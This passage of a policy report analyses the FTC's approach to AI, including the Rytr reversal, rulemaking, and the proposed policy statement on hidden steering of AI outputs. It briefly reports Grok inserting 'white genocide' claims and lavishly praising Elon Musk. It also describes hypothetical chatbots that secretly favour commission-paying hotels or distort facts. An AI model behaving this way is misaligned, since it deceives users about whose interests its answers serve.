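The Exxon reversal drew sharper public criticism than the Rytr reversal. MLex's *Former FTC members 'baffled' by Ferguson's move to modify Exxon-Pioneer decree* (2025) reports that Slaughter and Bedoya, the two Democrats whom Trump had fired, could not understand why Ferguson was "so eager" to let Sheffield join Exxon's board. Law firms' commentary on Rytr mostly advised clients on what the decision meant for them. Maneesha Mithal, a former FTC official now in private practice, had already told Bloomberg Law in July 2025 that the review of past orders was a "signal of AI deregulation at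 the federal level".

In the FTC's announcement, Mufarrige said that condemning a technology because of its potential misuse was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty", and that the agency was targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm". About half an hour later, according to Reed Smith, the FTC announced that it had warned ten companies about possible violations of its rule on fake reviews. The agency had dropped its case against the maker of a tool that could write fake reviews, but it was still willing to pursue businesses that used them.

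### What happened to the other AI orders

Rytr's order appears to be the only one the FTC had cancelled under the AI Action Plan by August 2026. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a survey for the law firm Holland & Knight, discusses no other cancelled AI order. This is a modest visible effect for a review of more than a dozen orders and injunctions. The FTC could also have dropped some investigations without announcing it, because investigations are usually private.

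The FTC has kept its order against DoNotPay, the seller of the "robot lawyer", and Ferguson and Meador cited it in the Rytr decision as an example of the enforcement they would continue. FBA Machine, from the same 2024 sweep, agreed to a settlement that bans it from selling business opportunities and includes a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because of the company's inability to pay. DiResta reports that the FTC finalised an order against Workado, which allegedly exaggerated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. In each case the FTC alleged that the company had misled its own customers, so the objections to the Rytr complaint would not help these companies much.

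The FTC faced a harder case in June 2026, when it asked for public comments on a petition from X Corp., formerly Twitter, to cancel a 2022 privacy order or end it in December 2026 (FTC, 2026). Twitter had paid $150 million for targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that users had provided for account security. X said that the company behind the violations no longer existed, that everyone responsible had left, and that the order was costing it millions of dollars for no valid purpose.

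AI is also part of X's argument, according to a July letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). The letter urged Ferguson to reject the petition and warned that X's reasoning would let any company escape FTC oversight by changing its name. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and 14 other organisations also opposed the petition, while the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limited government, supported it and criticised FTC consent orders more generally. *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* (Swift, 2026) predicted that other large technology companies would probably seek release from their own privacy orders if X succeeded.

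It is unclear whether the FTC has ruled on X's petition. Its reasoning for Rytr would not be enough to grant the petition, because X does not deny the "underlying failures" that led to the order. To release X on the ground that the order unduly burdens AI, the FTC would have to compare an actual burden with an actual benefit to users, which it never had to do for Rytr.

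## What "no appetite" for AI rules means

Five weeks after the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, Mufarrige indicated that the agency would not write rules for AI. *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (Coyer, 2026) quoted him as saying "there's no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking pipeline. He was speaking in Washington on 27 January 2026 at the Privacy State of the Union, a conference organised by the law firm Kelley Drye & Warren and three other groups.

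His remark was only about new AI rules. He told the audience to "stay tuned" for rules on other subjects and said the FTC's rulemaking would be much more "sparing" than under President Biden. He did not say that AI companies would escape enforcement, and Section 5 and the FTC's existing rules still apply to them.

The remark also has no legal force. Only the commissioners can vote to propose a rule, and Mufarrige did not announce a vote. But he was probably describing a settled view, because Republican commissioners had said similar things in 2025. That April, Holyoak warned against "misguided enforcement actions or excessive regulation", according to Law360's *FTC's Holyoak Wants 'Predictable' Regulatory Space For AI* (2025). A month later, Ferguson called comprehensive AI rules "risky", as Swift reported in *Ferguson says US FTC privacy enforcement accepts ad tech 'tradeoffs'* (2025).

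### How the FTC writes a rule

Section 18 of the FTC Act lets the FTC write rules that "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive. Such a rule therefore spells out what Section 5 already prohibits, and the FTC cannot use one to regulate AI in general. The FTC must also find that the practice is prevalent, explain why it is unfair or deceptive, and assess the rule's economic effect.

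The 2024 rule against fake reviews is a good example of the process. The dates and figures below come from the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024).

| Step | What happens | Consumer review rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The FTC describes a problem and asks whether it should write a rule | 8 November 2022, with 42 relevant comments |
| Proposed rule | The FTC publishes a draft and its evidence that the practices are prevalent | 31 July 2023, with 100 relevant comments |
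| Informal hearing | People who asked to speak do so before a presiding officer, who can allow cross-examination on disputed facts | 13 February and 6 March 2024 |
| Recommended decision | The presiding officer reports on the disputed facts | 8 May 2024 |
| Final rule | The commissioners vote and publish their findings | Announced on 14 August 2024 and published on 22 August |
| Start date | Companies must comply | 21 October 2024 |

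The process took just over 23 months, and this was a fairly easy rule to write. Most commenters supported it, and the commissioners approved it 5-0, according to Manatt's *FTC Issues Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials*. A rule on AI would probably attract far more opposition.

Even so, the hearing stage lasted nearly three months because of one disputed fact, whether companies' compliance costs would be minimal. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association with over 700 members, relied on two surveys that drew 18 and 19 responses. FTC staff cross-examined its witness. The presiding officer concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show whether the costs would be minimal, and the FTC went ahead with the rule.

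A court can throw out a rule if the FTC skips a required step in making it. In 2025 one appeals court struck down an FTC rule on car sales because the agency had not published the advance notice its own regulations required. Another struck down a rule on subscriptions because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. A district judge had already blocked a third rule, a ban on most non-compete agreements, mainly because she found the FTC had no authority to issue it. According to the FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the agency formally removed the car and non-compete rules in February 2026 and restored the older version of the subscription rule.

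### What a rule adds

A rule lets the FTC seek a civil penalty for a first violation if the company broke the rule knowingly, which Section 5 alone does not. The maximum was $51,744 per violation when the FTC issued the consumer review rule, so a business that bought 100 fake reviews could have owed over $5 million. The actual total might be much lower because, as the FTC noted, courts decide how to count violations and must consider other factors before setting a penalty.

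A rule also makes it easier to get money back for consumers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency had relied on for decades did not authorise such payments. The FTC can still negotiate refunds in a settlement, but it has less bargaining power if a court could not order them. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of a Senate hearing on 15 April, Ferguson said while discussing companies that recruit people to sell their products that he could not generally return money to victims under Section 5 alone, but "With a rule I could."

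Finally, a rule gives notice to a whole industry. A company that has never dealt with the FTC can read the rule and the agency's explanation of it, which in this case took up 46 pages of the Federal Register and included responses to individual objections. The Rytr order gave other companies much less guidance.

### Whether the review rule reaches AI toolmakers

The consumer review rule prohibits businesses from creating, selling or buying fake reviews. It also prohibits paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, hiding reviewers' ties to the business, passing off review sites they run as independent, suppressing criticism with threats, and buying or selling fake followers. A review counts as fake if it materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was.

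The rule's text does not mention AI, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, but FTC guidance applies the rule to AI-written reviews. The agency's summary gave "AI-generated fake reviews" as an example of reviews by people who do not exist, NutraIngredients-USA reported in *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024). So a garage door company that posts 50 invented reviews breaks the rule whether an employee or a chatbot wrote them.

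It is harder to say whether the chatbot's maker would break the rule too. The FTC could not have tested this in its complaint against Rytr, because it published the complaint 26 days before the rule took effect. The rule makes it unlawful to "write, create, or sell" a fake review. The FTC explained that the rule would generally cover brokers because customers pay them to provide fake reviews. Rytr's customers also paid for a service that produced reviews, and the complaint alleged that Rytr had "created" false content.

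However, the rule defines a consumer review as one published on a website that displays reviews. A draft that stays on a customer's computer is not yet a review, so the FTC would again have trouble if it could not find a posted one. The maker could also argue that it sells software and that the customer creates the review. This seems the more natural reading for a general chatbot, but it is less convincing for a dedicated review generator that invents the reviewer's experience.

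Whether a toolmaker counts as a creator of fake reviews matters because the ban on creating and selling them does not explicitly require the business to know they are false. The ban on buying them covers only businesses that knew or should have known. If a court treated a toolmaker as a creator, the FTC could prove a violation without the evidence of knowledge that Ferguson and Meador found missing in the Rytr case, though it would still need to show knowledge to collect a civil penalty. The current commissioners are unlikely to try this argument, but the rule's wording would allow a later commission to do so.

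### The ten warning letters

The FTC sent its first known batch of warnings under the rule to ten companies, and announced them the day it cancelled the Rytr order. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the agency had "reason to believe" that each company had broken the rule. The FTC redacted the companies' names and the details of what each had done. The examples it gave were paying employees for five-star reviews from their friends and family, and getting reviews from people who had never used the product.

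*FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (Mon, 2025) reports that the letters gave companies five days to respond and warned of civil penalties. They were not formal findings that anyone had broken the rule. Mufarrige said they showed "the agency's readiness to enforce the rule" (Gennaro, 2025, *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews*).

The letters are good evidence that the commissioners do not object to all rules. Ferguson voted for this one, which bans fake reviews, in August 2024, a month before he dissented from the Rytr complaint. He apparently accepted the ban but not the FTC's theory against Rytr, whose software could write such reviews.

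The warning letters are weaker evidence of vigorous enforcement. When the FTC sent them, the consumer review rule had been in force for 14 months, and DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) identifies only one earlier case alleging a violation. None of the published examples involves AI, so the letters also do not show how the FTC would treat a company that makes AI tools.

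### The unfinished impersonation proposal

The FTC has come closest to a rule for AI toolmakers with a proposal about impersonation. In early 2024, it dropped the supplier clause from its rule against posing as a government agency or a business, then immediately asked for comments on a replacement.

The replacement would apply to companies that know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. When the FTC announced the proposal, it gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text. The proposal would also protect individuals from impersonation, which scammers can now do by cloning a person's voice.

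The FTC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal to extend its impersonation rule. Its 2026 statement of priorities does not list the extension among current projects, and mentions the rule only in a footnote, among those that members of the public raised when the White House budget office asked which regulations to cut. The proposal has probably stalled, which would fit what Mufarrige said about the pipeline.

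That is a little surprising, because the proposal uses the same knowledge standard that Ferguson and Meador endorsed when they cancelled the Rytr order. It would not have allowed the FTC to ban a tool merely because someone might misuse it. If the commissioners objected to the 2024 case mainly because it lacked a knowledge requirement, they should find this proposal easier to accept than most AI rules.

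### Whether the signal held

The FTC's official documents from 2026 are consistent with Mufarrige's remark. In its statement of priorities, the agency described its job as "a cop on the beat" and "not to make the rules." That description is odd because Congress gave the agency rulemaking power in Section 18, as the agency acknowledges a few sentences later. It promises "narrowly tailored" rules where rules are necessary, but does not list one on AI.

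The FTC also announced in its statement of priorities that it was rescinding a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, such as face and voice data. The agency argued that the policy went beyond existing law and discouraged innovation. Companies that use facial recognition lost guidance on how the FTC might apply Section 5 to them, but Section 5 itself did not change.

Mufarrige (2026) gave a fuller account of his views on 12 March in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. He called himself "no friend to sweeping, economy-wide rules" but denied that he opposed all rules. He supports a narrow rule if Congress has authorised it, the evidence is strong and it would fix a clearly defined market failure. He gave two examples of rules the FTC was considering, one on hidden fees in rental housing and one on subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. On AI, he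 discussed lawsuits over deceptive marketing and a study of companion chatbots, for which the FTC had ordered seven companies to provide information.

Meador was more categorical. At a conference of privacy professionals on 30 March, he rejected "ex ante regulations to set rules of the road for everybody", meaning rules that tell companies in advance what to do. Duball (2026) notes in *FTC Commissioner Meador stresses agency preference for 'case-by-case' enforcement* that he was speaking for himself and that the subject came up in questions about data security and AI-generated content. Taken literally, his statement conflicts with the rental housing proposal the FTC had published less than three weeks earlier, but he may have been thinking only of digital issues.

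In April the commissioners took the same position before the Senate. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) says the agency is encouraging growth in AI by targeting companies that deceive people, "rather than burdening innovation by regulation". Ferguson told senators that the agency must not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator".

The FTC has since proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that would explain existing law, but as of early December it does not appear to have proposed a binding rule specifically about AI. So Mufarrige's description has remained accurate for most of a year.

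The rule on grocery and food delivery fees that the FTC began considering on 14 April comes close to an exception. Ferguson told senators that many of the agency's questions to the public concerned personalised pricing. Companies often use software to estimate how much each customer will pay, so a rule about delivery charges could limit what some AI systems do. Ferguson had also asked his staff whether the FTC needed a policy statement on disclosing personalised prices. The agency may be more willing to regulate a specific commercial practice that involves AI than to write what it would call an AI rule.

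### The case for deciding case by case

Meador mainly argues that the FTC cannot foresee the problems it will face. He said markets keep producing problems that "we hadn't thought of even a year ago", and that whether AI-generated content deceives people depends on what a reasonable user expects. The history of the review rule supports him. The FTC published its advance notice three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time the rule took effect, anyone could generate fake reviews for free. The rule still applied because it prohibited a kind of lie regardless of how someone produced it. A rule about the technology might have been obsolete before it took effect.

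Drafting errors are another risk. The first version of the review rule would have banned reviews and testimonials by someone who "does not exist". After trade associations objected that this was too broad, the FTC realised that it might also prohibit harmless uses of virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that appear in advertisements, and limited the ban to material misrepresentations. A badly worded rule could affect thousands of companies, far more than the one directly affected by a badly chosen case. But the public comments allowed the FTC to correct this mistake before it did any damage, so the example also supports the rulemaking process.

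Ferguson's argument about cost is harder to assess. At the Senate hearing, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee, asked about a Biden-era FTC proposal on AI and algorithmic pricing that the agency never published. Ferguson said the FTC's economists had made a preliminary estimate and that "the costs were staggering". He declined to give details because the analysis was confidential, but Cruz mentioned reports of more than $65 billion over ten years. Outsiders cannot check that figure without the draft rule or the economists' assumptions. Nobody at that point in the hearing mentioned an estimate of the benefits, although Mufarrige had written a month earlier that a proper rulemaking considers both.

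The FTC's limited authority is probably the best reason to avoid a broad rule. Congress has not passed a general AI law, and courts have recently been strict about agencies' powers. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A general AI safety rule under Section 18 would be very vulnerable in court. This reasoning does not apply to a narrow rule against a deceptive practice, because Section 18 authorises such rules.

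The FTC may also lack the evidence for a rule on AI toolmakers. It relied partly on past enforcement cases to show that fake reviews were prevalent. It has far fewer cases about AI tools that help customers deceive people, and it has reversed its order in the best known one, against Rytr. Bringing more cases first could be a sensible way to find out whether a rule is necessary.

### The case for rules

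If the FTC relies on individual cases, companies learn what it prohibits from its actions against others. Meador accepts this, and said that enforcement actions would continue to serve as notice to the market. That works well for simple deception, because a company does not need a rule to know that it should not lie about its product's accuracy. But the Rytr case raised questions that this approach handles badly, such as whether a company that keeps logs of its customers' requests has to read them. Companies still cannot tell, and may not find out until the FTC sues someone.

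Most of these cases also end in settlements, which do not set a precedent. Cruz complained at the April hearing that FTC settlements often "read more like legislation than case-specific remedies", and that companies accept them to avoid a damaging public fight. He was arguing for limits on consent orders, but his complaint is also a reason to prefer rules. When the FTC wrote the review rule, critics could question the evidence at a hearing and challenge the rule in an appeals court. Other AI companies could comment on the Rytr settlement, but they had no comparable way to test the FTC's evidence.

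Rules are also harder to reverse than consent orders. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order without notice to the public. To repeal the review rule, it would have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that could survive a challenge in court. The Rytr order lasted 371 days, about half the time it took to write the review rule. The stability of rules would benefit companies as well as consumers, since the next commission would also find it harder to abandon a rule that protected toolmakers.

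This advantage has limits. Courts can strike down a rule, as they did with the three that the FTC removed from its books in February, and commissioners who dislike a rule can stop enforcing it. A mistake can also last longer when it is written into a rule.

The arguments for waiting are convincing for a comprehensive AI rule, which the FTC probably could not defend in court, but much weaker for a narrow one. The impersonation proposal covers a single practice, applies only to suppliers that know or have reason to know of the impersonation, and has already been through a round of public comments. Meador himself said the FTC was most likely to act on AI in impersonation scams, because the technology is "lowering the barriers to entry into scamming". In finishing that rule, the FTC could decide whether warning signs in unread logs give a supplier reason to know. It would first need evidence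 that suppliers commonly ignore such signs, which an increase in scammers does not prove.

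## The proposed policy statement on AI accuracy

Five months after Mufarrige said there was no appetite for AI rules, the FTC proposed a policy that would affect nearly every company selling an AI model. In the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), docket FTC-2026-0859, Ferguson and Meador argued that a company may deceive its customers if it sells an AI system as accurate but secretly steers the system's answers towards some other goal. They approved the draft 2-0 on 1 July 2026.

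The proposal concerns what a company tells its customers about its own product. Under it, the FTC would have to prove ordinary deception. It would not need the means-and-instrumentalities theory from the Rytr case, or evidence that the company knew what its customers were doing.

### The executive order behind the proposal

The policy statement originated in Executive Order 14365, on limiting state regulation of AI, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, eleven days before the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. Section 7 required Ferguson to issue a statement explaining how the FTC Act's ban on deception applies to AI models and when the Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models", a phrase the FTC quoted in its announcement. The order gave him 90 days, until 11 March 2026, so the draft was almost four months late. Arnold & Porter (2026) note that the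 order singled out Colorado's AI law as an example.

The order presupposed that Section 5 sometimes overrides such laws and left open only when it does. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights organisation, and eight other groups urged the FTC to withdraw the statement, which they said came from "partisan priorities, not from Commission findings". The statement's political origin does not make its legal argument wrong, but it probably explains why a document about deceptive marketing focuses so heavily on state law.

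### What counts as steering

The FTC says AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within technical and resource limits. It cites marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including Anthropic's description of its Claude model as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC concludes that customers reasonably expect systems to be designed to produce the best output they can. In a passage quoted by the law firm Steptoe, it says a company is probably deceiving customers if it steers outputs "toward objectives other than those that consumers ask for or expect".

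In the FTC's main example, a developer secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The motive makes no difference, whether the developer is following its own politics, responding to public pressure or obeying a state law.

Ordinary mistakes do not count as steering, even if the model invents facts. The FTC also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. It accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once, and that customers will often expect this. The theory therefore covers only hidden objectives that customers would not expect. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line for bias "may be difficult to draw".

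The theory is easiest to accept in a commercial setting. Suppose a chatbot promises to find the best hotel for a traveller's budget but secretly favours hotels that pay its developer a commission. The traveller would want to know about the commissions, and few people would object if the FTC sued.

The theory is much harder to apply to questions with no single correct answer. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, gives the examples of marriage advice and a judgment on a contested historical question. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, wants the agency to limit the theory to claims it can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to.

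Other critics say there is no unsteered model to use as a benchmark. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), which the two advocacy groups filed jointly with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains that a newly trained language model reproduces patterns in text and is not much use for answering questions. Developers make it useful through further training, which depends partly on people deciding which answers are better. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes a similar criticism. This is a good objection to treating every design choice as a distortion, but it doesn't apply to the hotel example, because a developer can secretly change a model's recommendations for money even if no neutral version of the model ever existed.

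### What a company would have to disclose

A company could avoid liability by telling customers what its model is designed to do. The FTC says the company would have to "make clear" that it puts other objectives ahead of those that customers requested or would otherwise expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further a system departs from what customers expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be.

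Sayyed thinks this part follows the FTC's long-standing policy on deception. But the agency gives no sample wording, and Steptoe says there is little guidance on which disclosures would be adequate. A developer could reasonably wonder whether a notice at sign-up is enough or must appear beside each affected answer.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the FTC would in effect make companies confess to putting ideology above accuracy. They think the government could more safely require factual disclosures, such as a model's sources of training data or its system prompt (the standing instructions its developer writes for it). They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Disclosing a system prompt would reveal an instruction to favour certain hotels, for example, but might not reveal a preference the developer trained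 into the model.

### Colorado's law and the supposed conflict

Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring and lending. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), xAI sued to block the Act on 9 April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a court order on 27 April temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it. In May Colorado's legislature replaced the Act with a new law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

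Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC had therefore criticised a law that had already changed. The agency acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" its law, but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns". It described the law as requiring companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse results for a protected group even if nobody intended them.

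That description seems to fit the old law better. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the new law requires developers to supply documentation and requires businesses that use AI for important decisions to notify the people affected. It also divides responsibility between developers and users when someone sues under existing discrimination law. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. This is fairly close to Ferguson and Meador's view in the Rytr case that a toolmaker should not have to answer for everything its customers might do.

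Federal law can override a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. Such a law would conflict, but Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the FTC has not identified one.

The FTC's remedy also undermines its argument. If a clear disclosure prevents deception, a company can adjust its model to satisfy Colorado, tell customers that it has done so, and obey both laws. The laws would conflict if Colorado prohibited the disclosure, but its new law mostly requires companies to tell people more. Sayyed recommends replacing the whole discussion with the simpler point, which the three groups also accept, that obeying a state law does not excuse deceptive marketing.

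### A hiring model as an example

Suppose a developer sells employers a model that ranks job applications. The developer advertises that the model finds "the candidates most likely to succeed". In tests, the model shortlists 20% of men and 10% of women. The developer worries about liability under a state anti-discrimination law, so it changes the model until it shortlists 18% of men and 15% of women. It tells nobody about the change and keeps the same advertisement.

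The FTC would have to prove three things:

1. **A representation, omission or practice.** This is the easy part. The developer made a claim about how the model ranks people and did not mention the change.
2. **Likely to mislead a reasonable customer.** This depends on how the developer changed the model. It may have removed a penalty for career breaks that had nothing to do with performance at work. The ranking would then be more accurate and the advertisement closer to the truth. If the developer instead removed a factor that did predict performance, such as recent experience in a similar job, the employer would be getting something different from what the advertisement promised.
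3. **Material.** Employers choosing between hiring tools would probably want to know that the developer had given up some accuracy.

The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC is wrong to assume that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The assumption is false as a general rule, because the first version of the example reduces bias and improves accuracy. But the second version is also realistic, and a developer may not know which one applies until it tests the model.

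Even in the second version, the FTC would need to show what employers expect. Employers are themselves subject to discrimination law, including the federal Civil Rights Act, and may assume that any hiring tool on sale takes account of it. An employer who assumed this would not be misled. A survey could show what employers expect, but the FTC's general claim about trust in AI does not.

A notice beside each ranking would probably resolve the issue. It could say that the developer left out some useful information to reduce differences between groups.

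### Whether this is rulemaking by another name

The statement would not have the legal force of a rule. If the FTC sued the hiring developer, it would still have to prove every element of deception, and it would not have the extra power to seek penalties that a rule provides.

An agency that treats a policy statement as law risks losing in court. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission published principles for an open internet and said it was not adopting rules. Three years later it tried to enforce the principles against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, holding that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The FTC is in a stronger position in one respect, because Congress has given it power over deceptive marketing, but the precedent is more of a problem for its attempt to override state laws.

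Sayyed thinks the FTC would need a formal rulemaking to impose binding industry-wide duties with that effect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF doubt that even a rule would work, because Congress has not clearly given the agency power to set national standards for AI outputs. Both could be right, depending on the rule. The FTC could probably defend a narrow rule against hidden commissions in chatbot recommendations, but a rule on ideological accuracy would be much harder to defend.

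The statement could still work much like a rule in practice. An FTC investigation is expensive even if the company wins, and the three groups argue that a vague standard pushes developers to be overcautious. If so, the FTC would get much of the compliance a rule would bring without having to build a record or defend it in court. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Meador's preference for deciding case by case, because he voted to tell every AI developer how the FTC would judge its design choices before the agency had brought a case on the theory.

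A company facing conflicting demands from Colorado and the FTC would probably obey Colorado and add a disclosure, which Steptoe describes as a possible way to comply with both. From January 2027, Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land, although the litigation may delay enforcement. A first case under Section 5 is a smaller financial threat. Dropping the adjustment to satisfy the FTC would be riskier, because the company could still face claims under discrimination law.

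The statement would burden some companies more than others. Steptoe expects it to matter particularly to banks and financial technology companies, which use AI to approve loans and detect fraud. They would have to check whether each adjustment for fairness or legal compliance changes what customers think they are buying. A general chatbot's developer might find it easier to tone down its advertising. But that may not be enough, because the FTC judges customers' expectations partly by the nature of AI products, not only by how they are advertised.

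### The evidence compared with Rytr's

Ferguson and Meador criticised the Rytr complaint for its lack of facts, but their own proposal contains less evidence of actual conduct than the complaint did.

| Question | Rytr complaint, 2024 | Proposed statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the product do? | Four sample reviews with invented details | Mostly hypothetical examples, plus a news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks |
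| How often? | Rytr's usage records | No figures |
| What did consumers see? | No posted review | Marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
| What did consumers believe? | No deceived shopper | A figure on how rarely people check AI answers, but no survey of what they expect |

The news report was a Fox News story from April 2026. Sayyed calls it the FTC's central evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts. He argues that an agency that makes advertisers support their claims should meet a comparable standard. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) found that all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical. The exception was a conventional case about exaggerated claims for an AI customer service tool.

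The FTC has a good reply to the complaint that it names no deceived consumer, because deception law does not require one. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes in its comment that the agency must show a material misrepresentation or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers, but not that it fooled anyone in particular. Unlike an unfairness charge, a deception charge does not depend on substantial injury. The theory also concerns a developer's own claims, so the FTC does not have to predict the conduct of an intervening customer. And a policy statement accuses nobody, whereas the Rytr order restricted a named company.

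This reply is less useful against the complaint that the FTC names no false advertisement, because in a real case the FTC would have to identify a claim first. It can infer an implied claim from an advertisement if the meaning is reasonably clear. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, of how customers understood the advertisement. Sayyed thinks slogans like "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, exaggeration that buyers do not take seriously. "Accurate" is a more specific promise, but still very different from promising that a model has no other objectives.

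The FTC claims that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time, citing a Forbes column on Anthropic's research. If so, a misleading answer could do a lot of damage. But this figure, the best in the statement, does not show what people expect of AI. As Sayyed points out, they may rely on a system while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law.

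Ferguson and Meador's claim about what AI customers expect needs more support by the standard they applied to the Rytr complaint. The FTC could get that support by surveying customers and ordering developers to describe how they train their models. PPC Land reports that the agency cites the Rytr reversal in the new statement as a sign of its restraint towards AI.

### Free speech and political balance

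A case about hidden hotel commissions would be fairly safe from a free-speech challenge because it would concern misleading advertising. A case about an AI model's answers on politics or history would be less safe. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and said the government may not "un-bias" private speech. The Court did not decide whether training an AI model is also protected expression.

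Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would declare that readers expect accuracy and order any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent warning. The comparison is effective against a case about a model's opinions, but weaker if a company has made a specific promise about how its model works, because the FTC could test that promise without judging the opinions. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) summarise the objection in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, saying that the government may not install itself as "the arbiter of truth".

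Ferguson himself had raised free-speech objections in the Rytr case. The new proposal is less restrictive than a ban because it would let companies keep their models if they disclosed enough. But it would involve the FTC much more directly in the content of AI output on disputed subjects.

The choice of examples makes this problem worse. Sayyed notes that the FTC's examples of steering, which include "equity" and the correction of historical injustices, all point in one political direction. Yet customers also fail to get what they asked for when a model refuses their request for an undisclosed safety reason. Sayyed suggests treating every hidden objective alike, unless there is evidence that customers expect some and not others. That would make the policy easier to defend in court, but it might also require developers to disclose many ordinary safety measures.

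The FTC could have considered real incidents. In 2025 Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. After another update, Grok praised Elon Musk extravagantly. Since xAI advertises Grok as truth-seeking, a deliberate change of this kind would illustrate the theory better than any hypothetical. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF complained in July that the FTC had taken no action against xAI, and saw this as a sign that the agency would enforce the policy unevenly.

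Some critics share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws nationwide, most of them in the states, and agrees that a patchwork of rules would hold back developers. But the institute wants Congress to solve the problem with one national policy. It does not accept the FTC's theory of deception and opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the agency.

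Clear endorsements are harder to find. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national security think tank, describes the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*, which does not discuss the proposal, argues that companies should have to disclose the values and objectives built into their systems. Such a requirement would avoid some of the selectivity that Sayyed criticises if it applied to everyone, but it would need a new law or a binding rule, and this FTC has been reluctant to write binding rules.

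### Where the proposal stands

The public comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC then began processing the comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026). The agency does not appear to have finalised, revised or withdrawn the statement by early December, and nobody seems to have challenged it in court. A court would probably have considered a challenge premature, because a draft policy statement imposes no duties. Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so companies may have to start complying with it before they know the FTC's final position.

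## How the FTC has enforced existing law against AI companies

While its policy statement on AI accuracy remained a draft, the FTC kept applying existing law to AI companies case by case. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the agency still pursued companies for lying about their AI but had largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. That description fitted well until September 2026, when the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over the risks their products pose to consumers.

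### False claims about what AI can do

DoNotPay, another company in the 2024 sweep, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told people they could use the service to sue for assault without hiring a lawyer, and it offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check that output.

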